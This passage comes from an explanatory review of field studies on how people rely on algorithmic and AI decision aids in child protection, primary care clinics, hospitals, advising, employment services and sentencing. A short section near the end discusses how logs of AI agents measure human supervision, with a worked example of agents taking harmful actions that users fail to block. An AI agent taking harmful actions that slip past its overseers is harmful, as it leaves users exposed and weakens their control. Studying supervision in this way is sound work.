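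Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state to measure harm independently of the agency's decisions. Their index combined six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and drug exposure. Access to the tool reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

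The injury result is less certain than it may appear, because its p-value was 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Grimon and Mills registered the six kinds of visit in advance but not the index that combines them, and counting the visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.10). However, all six kinds became less common, and children whose scores were temporarily unavailable did no better than the control group. Both findings make it more likely that the scores helped.

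The teams did not investigate more families overall when they had the tool. At each score, they investigated nearly the same share of children with the tool as without it. A manager who measured success by how closely decisions followed the score would have concluded that the teams were ignoring it.

But the teams chose better among children with similar scores. Among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool than without it, though this difference was only marginally significant. Random assignment had made the children assessed with and without the tool equally at risk, so teams with scores were probably better at recognizing which children they could safely leave alone. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the tool, compared with 6% when they didn't. The investigators did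 not normally know the scores, so they were probably not just looking harder for injuries in high-scoring children.

### How the score may have helped

Grimon and Mills think the tool saved social workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what the score did not cover. To test this, they analysed notes from the teams' meetings. With the tool, teams were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The teams may have been asking whether something had changed in the family, and not just whether its record was bad.

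The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases: those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion took at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital. This fits the idea that the tool spared social workers some of the searching and let them think about the hard part of the decision. The tool did not shorten meetings.

The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Notes record only part of a discussion, and the researchers chose which words to count. They also can't rule out that seeing any score would have reminded teams to consider a family's history. Showing some teams a written summary of the history without a score would help separate these explanations.

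A high score did not always mean that another investigation would help. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the previous year, and many high-scoring children had open cases. Another investigation of these families might add little, while investigating a family with a low score and a worrying new allegation might prevent an injury. In Fribourg, caseworkers changed what they did in response to a poor prediction, whereas the more informative score in Colorado improved decisions without bringing them closer to its own ranking.

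Forcing the teams to rely more on the score, by investigating every child who received a 20, the highest risk score, would have brought little further benefit. Among children with that score whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and about 0.1 with it, so teams using the tool were already identifying most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit.

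Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had automatically investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They could not observe this, so they made assumptions that favoured the algorithm. For example, they assumed that any child investigated by a team but not selected by the algorithm would have been just as well off without the investigation. Even so, teams with the tool did at least as well as the algorithm alone in most scenarios. The difference was not statistically significant, so the result supports keeping human judgement but does not prove that it was better than automation.

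The trial therefore shows that the tool improved decisions, but it does not measure appropriate reliance as defined earlier. A score of 12 is neither right nor wrong for a single child, so researchers cannot calculate how often teams accepted errors. At another child protection agency, a software fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores, which allows a more direct test of reliance.

### Uncertain effects on equality

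Child protection agencies worry that an algorithm trained on past decisions will repeat past discrimination. In the Colorado trial, when teams had no scores, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had higher levels of harm than other children. The estimates suggest that the tool cut these gaps by 50% to 80%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant result for the four groups together, which the authors have since traced to an error in how their statistical software handled the calculation.

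The results on investigations are more striking, but they come from few children. Among children with below-average risk scores, teams without the tool were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Among Black children at all risk levels, the tool reduced investigations by an estimated 13 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

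A low score may have given teams a reason to reconsider a first impression of a family. But Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score mechanically, by investigating the highest-scoring 30% of children, would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income families than teams made on their own, with no sign that those children would have been safer.

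## Studies of AI in hospitals and clinics

A diagnosis or prescription can be right or wrong for a single patient, unlike a child protection score. Medical researchers can therefore use independent doctors' reviews of cases to compare how often clinicians followed good and bad advice from the AI. They have rarely done this in live care, where the advice can affect a patient's treatment.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, of which only 57 measured trust. Of these 57, 41 relied at least partly on clinicians' self-reports, 17 observed behaviour, and six used a measure of calibration, such as how often trust was appropriate. Eleven studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but none of their titles describes a trial in live care. Two of the eleven are literature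 reviews, although Strong and colleagues meant to include only primary research, and one is a retrospective study. Three others concern explanations or transparency in breast cancer diagnosis.

The wider evidence has the same limitation. About 86% of the 140 studies reported positive results, but most measured short-term performance on a task, and only 11 focused on putting a system into practice. Of 53 studies that dealt with explanations or statements of uncertainty, 38 reported clearer or more accurate interpretation. In 22, the effect depended on the format, and some formats increased mental effort or over-reliance.

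### Alerts and coaching in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after three years of training and an internship. In January 2025, Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool over nearly 40,000 visits.

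Whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends the notes so far to a language model, which at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks moderate concerns, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing but can still leave the decision unchanged.

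Penda randomly gave 57 clinicians access to the tool, about half of those at each of 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the other 49, so the researchers knew which alerts those clinicians would have seen.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final check of at least one part of the notes was red. At first it was 35% to 40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so clinicians who saw the alerts were doing little about them. Penda then chose respected clinicians at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and discussed real cases in which acting on an alert had improved care. It also told clinicians their "left in red" rate and how they ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

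Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. It was not randomized, and during the first month Penda also adjusted the alerts and fixed delays that had kept feedback from arriving in time. The clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally lost interest.

The "left in red" rate is also close to a measure of adherence, so it falls even when a clinician gives in to a bad alert. Ranking clinicians by it may encourage them to give in, as in Almog's model of reputation. Penda had checked its red alerts and found them generally sound, so the reward made sense on average. But one clinician complained that the tool rated injections red even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

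To find out whether care improved, 108 physicians rated 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

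The reviewers' judgments are better evidence than the fall in red alerts, because they assess the clinicians' decisions rather than whether the clinicians followed the tool. But the reviewers saw only the notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some visits may have looked better without the care being better. Two reviewers of the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

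Eight days later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

Clinicians may have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Those with the tool may have been making fewer mistakes before it could correct them, or they may have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up.

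### Alert fatigue

People who see too many unhelpful alerts begin to ignore them all, a problem known as alert fatigue. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) cite a review of 41 primary care studies in which alert overload and disrupted work were the most common obstacles to using decision support.

Alerts for rare conditions are especially prone to this, even when the software is fairly accurate. If r is the share of patients who have the condition, s the share of them the alert catches, and f the share of other patients for whom it goes off anyway, then

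share of alerts that are right = s × r ÷ [s × r + f × (1 − r)].

If 20 of every 1,000 patients have a condition, an alert that catches 80% of them but also goes off for 10% of the rest will produce 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 14% are right. Low adherence may therefore reflect clinicians' well-founded doubt about the alerts, but those who dismiss every alert will also dismiss the 16 correct ones, which may put those patients at risk.

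While testing AI Consult, Penda found that the tool kept showing red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that its clinicians did not normally have time to fill, so it made that threshold more lenient. Penda kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, because clinicians need these measurements to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Engineers also fixed a loop in which closing one red alert triggered another check, and often another alert, before the clinician had finished typing.

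Reducing the number of alerts creates a different risk. Karraz and Shahin use the term "AI omission trust" for treating the absence of an alert as evidence that the patient is safe. They argue that forced reflection cannot prevent this, because there is no recommendation for the clinician to reflect on. They offer no data, but the results from Penda show why the risk could matter. Reviewers found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the final check of the treatment was green, compared with 54% where it was yellow and 68% where it was red. These figures include visits in which clinicians never saw the colours, so they do not show that green ticks misled anyone.

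### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested almost the same tool in a larger study of patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without it and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. They defined treatment failure to include returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

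Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (margin of error from 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment could reverse the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without it. The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, so a modest benefit remains possible.

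The notes did improve. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of a more appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and those of a better treatment plan were 71% higher. The trial gave clinicians no added incentive to follow the tool's advice, which may have limited the advice's effect on patients.

The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as unsafe to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of cases.

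At most 232 of the 716 unjustified responses were outright rejections, because clinicians completely ignored the advice only 232 times. They completely followed it 195 times, so at least 289 of the unjustified responses must have come from clinicians who followed part of the advice. For instance, a clinician might have changed the drug without ordering the test that the tool also recommended. A simple count of accepted and rejected alerts would miss this kind of error. Clinicians may also have had good reasons for some responses that they never wrote down.

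These totals do not show how often clinicians followed the unsafe advice, but a study of an earlier version of the tool gives a figure for harmful advice.

### Harmful and helpful advice

In 2024, Penda's clinicians had to click a button to get advice from AI Consult. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use of the tool grew from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians used it mainly for difficult or unclear cases. They rated its answers about a third of the time, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive.

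Clinicians acted on the tool's advice much less often than these ratings would suggest. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked the tool for a full consultation. The advice was actively harmful in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 67 of them (58%). They used helpful advice to reduce a risk in their original notes 118 times, or 22% of the opportunities by the researchers' count.

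Taken at face value, these figures imply over-reliance of 58%, under-reliance of 78%, and discrimination of 22 − 58 = −36 percentage points, which is worse than choosing at random which advice to follow.

The situation was probably less alarming than it appeared. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing an incorrect test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then changed nothing would appear to have followed harmful advice, while one who changed nothing after the tool suggested a useful correction would be counted as rejecting helpful advice.

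Clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the visits, so inertia could explain much of the difference. Many of the 37 cases were also matters of judgement, and one reviewer contributed ten of them. To separate inertia from a real preference for bad advice, researchers would need to count only cases where following the tool meant changing the notes.

### Quick responses to sepsis alerts

Hospitals have used software for years to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. In 2023, Fixler and colleagues evaluated one such system, which Strong and colleagues describe. They tracked how often alerts led to action, whether staff completed screening and started the treatment protocol, and how many patients died from sepsis, adjusted for how ill patients were.

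Having both kinds of data makes it tempting to compare patients whose alerts got a quick response with those whose alerts did not. But clinicians choose which alerts to act on, and they may respond fastest when the illness is already obvious. Suppose 100 patients have obvious sepsis and 100 have vague symptoms, and that the speed of response makes no difference to who survives:

| | Patients | Quick response | Slow response | Deaths, whatever the response |
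|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious sepsis | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10% |
| Vague symptoms | 100 | 20 | 80 | 30% |

Of the 100 patients who get a quick response, 14 die (8 + 6). Of the 100 who get a slow one, 26 die (2 + 24). Responding quickly appears to cut deaths by almost half, although it has no effect in this example. The comparison can also make quick responses look worse than they are if staff respond fastest to the patients closest to death.

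Adjusting for severity helps only if the records include whatever made the illness obvious. A well-staffed ward may also answer alerts faster and give better care in general. Even if acting quickly did help patients, that would not show that staff were good at telling true alerts from false ones. Randomly assigning some wards to have the alert would avoid the problem of who chose to respond but, as with Alibaba's assistant, it would measure the effect of having access to the tool rather than of using it.

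### Colonoscopy without AI after routine use

Relying on an AI system could also change how well clinicians work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect polyps, growths in the bowel. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

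*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a decline remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

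A comment quoted by Scimex, which publishes science press releases, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* is more cautious. The study was not randomized and compared two short periods in one country, so a seasonal pattern, a longer trend or a change in the patients could have caused the decline. The patients examined without AI may also have been a different mix once AI was available. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another group's colonoscopy data, takes the opposite view, as its title indicates.

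Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully when the software was off, because they were used to it marking polyps on the screen. If so, reminding them to search thoroughly might be enough, while lost skill would require practice to regain. Either problem would make it harder for doctors to notice what the AI misses and avoid over-relying on it.

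At Penda, by contrast, clinicians' first attempts seemed to improve as they used AI Consult. But Korom and colleagues measured this using the tool's own assessment of the notes, and they did not take the tool away to see whether the improvement lasted.

### Asking doctors whether to trust a diagnosis

Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tested whether doctors rely on AI more appropriately when asked to consider whether it is right. Twenty physicians in Japan had three minutes for each written case. The cases were based on past patients, so the study did not observe live care.

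For each of 20 cases, every physician saw a medical history and an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses, then suggested up to three diagnoses. The researchers chose the cases so that the list included the correct diagnosis in half of them. Ten randomly chosen physicians were also asked whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list. They gave the correct diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the ten who were not asked, a difference that could be due to chance.

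The physicians judged the list correctly in 61.5% of cases. Their 200 answers show that they had much more trouble recognizing bad lists than good ones:

| Physician's judgement | Correct diagnosis on the list | Correct diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|
| "It is on the list" | 87 | 64 |
| "It is not on the list" | 13 | 36 |

The physicians trusted 87% of the good lists and 64% of the bad ones, a difference of only 23 percentage points. Afterwards, they typically estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the control group. That difference was not statistically significant either, but there was no sign that the question made physicians more sceptical.

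The question failed to help partly because it gave the physicians no new information. In the drone simulation that inspired the study, a system warned people when they were relying on it too much. The Japanese physicians had no such warning, no record of the AI's past accuracy and no indication of which lists were doubtful. To tell whether the correct diagnosis was missing from a list, they more or less had to know it already, which was what they needed help with.

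Physicians who recognize a bad list may still not know the right diagnosis. They diagnosed correctly only 54.5% of the time when they judged the AI's list correctly, and 20.8% of the time when they misjudged it. This difference does not prove that better judgement of the AI improved their diagnoses, because a physician who already knows the answer will find both tasks easy. With only ten physicians in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

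Clinicians can still rely on AI inappropriately when they receive feedback on its accuracy. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 invented cases each and told them after every case whether the AI had been right. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. Every participant received feedback, so the experiment does not show whether feedback reduced these errors.

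## What records and observation of deployed systems show

Records of accidents and everyday work with AI tools can reveal behaviour that no experiment has tested. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, a software fault showed child protection staff false risk scores. It would be unethical to do this on purpose to see whether they noticed. But because nobody assigned the workers to different conditions, it is harder to tell why they acted as they did.

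### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Staff on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records about the family to score most reports from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. Staff see the highest score that either model gives to any child in the report. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report for "mandatory" investigation, but staff can decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

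After the launch, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the models' inputs, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff had seen with scores recalculated from the correct inputs and found that most were the same or close. The recalculated scores may reflect a little information from after the call, because some records had since changed, for example when a different adult became the suspected perpetrator.

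Staff investigated 66% of all flagged reports, but only 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken flags, so the gap in investigation rates between correct and mistaken flags must have been more than nine percentage points. The 57% overstates over-reliance, because staff investigated about 45% of all reports anyway, and a call can justify an investigation even if the family's score is low.

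Staff coped better with scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings support these choices. Among the families investigated in that range, more than half of those with understated scores were accepted for services, compared with 15% of the others.

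De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the underlying records was a key reason. Staff could look up a family's history and find the correct information even when the tool's inputs were wrong. Staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, and new staff who have always had a score may be less able to work without one. The tool did not display its inputs. Displaying them might have exposed the false zeros, or persuaded staff that they no longer needed to check the records.

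The staff may not have been noticing errors at all. A worker who ignored the score and judged each family from the call and the records would also have investigated more of the families whose correct scores were high. Among reports that deserved a flag, the share investigated did rise from 58% to 71% when the tool launched. But staff then investigated about the same share of these reports whether the displayed score was high or low. If they had been following it, they should have investigated fewer of the families whose scores were too low. Perhaps having the tool led them to look harder at family histories in general.

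The correct score is also only a prediction, so this tests whether staff resisted errors caused by bad data. Errors in the model itself may be harder to catch because no record contains the right answer.

People may also resist errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations than mistakenly harsh ones. The Allegheny staff, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that understated the danger than scores that overstated it.

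### When experts depart from the algorithm

Most agencies have records of what the expert did and what happened next, but not of which outputs were faulty. As in the employment trials, the expert's decision can change the outcome, which makes it hard to judge whether the expert or the system was right.

Advisers at Georgia State University probably added useful information to an algorithm's warnings about struggling students. A randomized trial had found that a programme combining these warnings with intensive advising raised graduation rates. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs of 5,269 meetings held by five advisers to find out what the advisers contributed. The old risk scores were unavailable, so the study tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' results in ways that the students' records at enrolment could not explain.

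They paired students with nearly identical records and repeatedly swapped the advisers' actions within pairs at random. If the real actions matched later results better than almost all the shuffled versions did, then

P(good result | action, records) ≠ P(good result | records).

Five of the 20 kinds of action passed this test, including helping a student plan a degree and recommending a schedule. These five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded actions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of actions may have drawn on information the algorithm lacked. That estimate counts every action of the five kinds, including any routine ones.

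Schechtman and colleagues also prove that data of this kind cannot establish expertise. They define an action as expert if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm did not know, and it helps because of that knowledge. They constructed two models that produce identical data, one in which all three conditions hold and one in which they do not. For example, a student who asks for help with next term's schedule probably already intends to come back, so schedule advice would correlate with re-enrolment even if it made no difference. Three of the five kinds of action correlated with lower grades, which could mean that they did harm or that advisers were good at spotting students in trouble.

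The advisers' written notes help fill this gap. In a case based on a real one, an adviser learned that a student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, and planned a schedule with classrooms close together. Other notes mention money problems and career plans. But the test is easy to pass, because it matched students mainly on what the university knew at enrolment. An adviser could pass it just by reacting to last term's grades, which an algorithm could also use.

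Research on job counsellors has reached conflicting conclusions. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) found that counsellors in Flanders appeared to have valuable information about people's job prospects that the risk score missed. Rambjer objects that the study did not account for how counsellors' decisions affected who found work. If counsellors choose people they expect to struggle, and the counselling delays those people's job search, the counsellors will look like good forecasters because their own choice helped make the forecast come true.

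Rambjer's study of Sweden's employment service covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. An algorithm recommended that each person either look for work independently or join a support programme, and the caseworker decided. Caseworkers overruled 13.5% of recommendations overall, but 54% of those for a programme and only 9% of those for independent search.

People booked a time slot without knowing which caseworker they would meet, so the pairing was close to random. Rambjer could therefore compare people whose caseworkers often overruled the algorithm with people whose caseworkers rarely did. For each percentage point by which a caseworker's override rate was higher, the share of people who found full-time work within six months was 0.105 points lower. At the average override rate, the loss compared with never overruling is

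0.105 × 13.5 ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

Six months may be too soon to judge, since people on a programme have less time to look for work, but Rambjer found a similar result after excluding people who were still on one. After 12 months the estimated loss was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though the 12-month data covered fewer people.

Rambjer also estimated how many people would have found work without help, using the results of caseworkers who sent nearly everyone to search on their own. By this measure, 71% of caseworkers were better than chance at picking people who could find work alone, but only 20% were better than the algorithm, so on average their discretion made the selections less accurate.

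Some of the caseworkers' overrides were still well informed. Caseworkers had to record a reason whenever they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance, one of the support programmes. The table covers people they sent to search independently instead, and compares them with an estimated average of 55.6% for everyone in the study.

| Recorded reason | People | Found full-time work within six months, compared with average |
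|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already getting help funded by employer and union | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Ineligible because on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

A caseworker who hears about a job offer has information the algorithm lacks. A caseworker who gives in to a jobseeker's refusal may not be making a forecast. The comparison is rough because people recommended this programme had usually been unemployed longer than average.

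Judges in Virginia seem to have departed from an algorithm's recommendations because they had different aims. In 2002 the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences, and recommended that those with low scores avoid prison or jail, or at least serve a shorter term. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations. The score still influenced their decisions. Defendants who just qualified for a recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it.

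Stevenson and Doleac built their own prediction of reoffending and found that it was unrelated to judges' departures from the tool's recommendation. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to show leniency to defendants under 23 than to older defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so this leniency is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime. But courts have long treated the young as less blameworthy, and the judges were probably lenient on purpose. The tool did not clearly reduce reoffending. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have put fewer people behind bars but lengthened sentences for the young.

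These results show no sign that judges' discretion added information about risk, but the test could have missed it, because the researchers' prediction relied on written records and left out anything a judge learned only in court. Leniency towards young defendants does not explain all the departures. Among defendants whose scores were too high for a recommendation of leniency, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores.

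### What caseworkers say to one another

Researchers can learn why people depart from a score by listening to them decide. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which of 207 reports to investigate. As part of a larger trial, the county had randomly chosen which teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20. Those teams were supposed to form an initial view before opening the score, so the transcripts show what they thought before and after seeing it.

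When the score matched their view, caseworkers welcomed it and moved on. The researchers never saw them question such a score. Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the range useless. "That's a very neutral number for me," one said of a 12. The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score later went into care. Caseworkers could have used this to interpret a 12, but they discussed only the score.

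When the score differed from their own judgment, team members usually argued that it was wrong because the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or to single factors such as alcohol, or because it lacked context they had. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both cases, the team had planned not to investigate and the score was high.

If a team decides not to investigate and then opens a low score, the agency's log shows a decision that matches the score, although the score had no influence on it. Logs also don't show whether the reasons for an override were good. Caseworkers were right that the score left out the current allegation. But some assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, when the tool did not use criminal records, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. Better training could correct these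 misunderstandings if the agency knew about them.

The score always leaves out the current allegation. This is a sound objection, but a team can use it to dismiss any score it dislikes, much as Tapestry's allocators could always find fault with a simple formula. Forming a view before seeing the score may have made this more likely, because it gives people a position to defend against a good score, even though it also protects them from copying a bad one.

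Eiermann and colleagues did not track what happened to the children, so they cannot say whether the teams were right to stick to their decisions. The caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. They had also only recently started using the tool, and their habits may have changed since. In the other Colorado trial, described earlier, teams did not follow the scores either, yet injuries to children appeared to fall.

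### Logs of AI agents

Companies that make AI agents, such as Anthropic, can observe supervision on a much larger scale. They can use logs to count how often experienced users let an agent act without approving each step, and how often they interrupt it. But these counts are weak evidence of how well users supervised the agent.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful. One user approves each action without reading it. Another lets the agent run automatically but watches it, and blocks 15 harmful actions and 15 harmless ones.

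| | Approves each step | Watches and interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions approved individually | 1,000 | 0 |
| Interruptions | 0 | 30 |
| Harmful actions let through (over-reliance) | 100% | 25% |
| Harmless actions blocked (under-reliance) | 0% | 1.5% |

The first user looks far more careful if you consider only approvals. If experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, they may have learned to watch for trouble instead of checking every step. They may also have grown tired of approval requests and moved on to harder tasks, where agents make mistakes more often. Agents also improve between versions, and people who had bad experiences may have stopped using them, so a change in the average doesn't necessarily mean that users learned anything.

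The logs lack the ground truth needed to settle this. Interruptions cannot replace it, since users also interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds.

### Effects that fade

Records can cover years, which few experiments do. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, child protection teams could see a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The data run from October 2020 to September 2023 and include nearly two years with the tool.

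They conclude that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families and to use a less intrusive procedure for more of the cases they took up. Both effects were small and faded with time, even though teams consulted the score increasingly often. The teams may have already learned what they could from the scores, or they may have been opening the score out of habit and giving it little attention. Judges in Virginia also appeared to use risk scores less as the years passed. A trial lasting a few weeks would have missed these declines.

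It is much less certain that the score caused the differences between morning and afternoon. The county's timestamps were unreliable, so Haim and Vaithianathan could not tell which meetings before the tool's introduction had been in the morning, or check whether mornings had always been different. They probably had been, because with the tool in place, morning teams took up 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. If the tool reduced investigations, something else about mornings must have increased them.

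The Allegheny records have a similar limitation. Staff had access to the underlying records, had done the work before the tool was introduced, and saw a score without an explanation. Any of these might have protected them from the faulty scores. An agency that wants to know which one to copy would have to change them one at a time and compare the results.

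## Why these studies are hard to run

An agency that changed one feature of its tool at a time would need many cases to see any difference, mainly because a good AI system is rarely wrong. It would also need to know which outputs were wrong, and it would be experimenting on decisions that affect other people's lives.

### Too few errors

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new warning helps its staff catch more of an AI system's mistakes. Staff now catch 40% of wrong outputs, and the company hopes for 50%. It gives the warning to a random half of them. The number of wrong outputs that each group must see is roughly

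n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means that a useless warning would seem to make a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which means that the trial would detect a real improvement of this size 80% of the time. With catch rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the formula gives about 385 wrong outputs per group. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, each group has to handle about 7,700 cases to meet that many errors.

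This assumes that every case is independent. In practice some workers are more alert than others, so five errors seen by one worker tell researchers less than five errors seen by five workers. The usual correction is to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of wrong outputs each worker sees and ρ is the correlation between one worker's responses. If each worker handles 100 cases, m is 5. With a correlation of 0.05 the multiplier is 1.2, and the trial needs about 9,200 cases and 93 workers in each group.

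If the AI errs in only 1% of cases, the trial needs 38,500 cases per group even before this correction. This makes it harder to study how people handle the mistakes of more accurate systems.

Studying adherence takes much less data, because every case counts, not just those where the AI is wrong. Under the same assumptions, 23 workers per group with 100 cases each would be enough to detect a rise in adherence from 40% to 50%. This probably helps explain why so many field studies measure only adherence.

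The larger Nairobi trial shows how few errors a study may have to analyze. Of the 1,000 red alerts that experts reviewed, only about 42 were unsafe to some degree. If researchers had split those 42 between two versions of the tool, they could have reliably detected only differences of about 40 percentage points or more in how often clinicians resisted the unsafe alerts.

Researchers also can't use every case an organisation handles. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues had to leave out about 40% of referrals because they had no score, the law required staff to investigate them, or the family was already under investigation. In Douglas County, Eiermann and colleagues lost 11 of 52 filmed meetings because the recordings had not saved properly.

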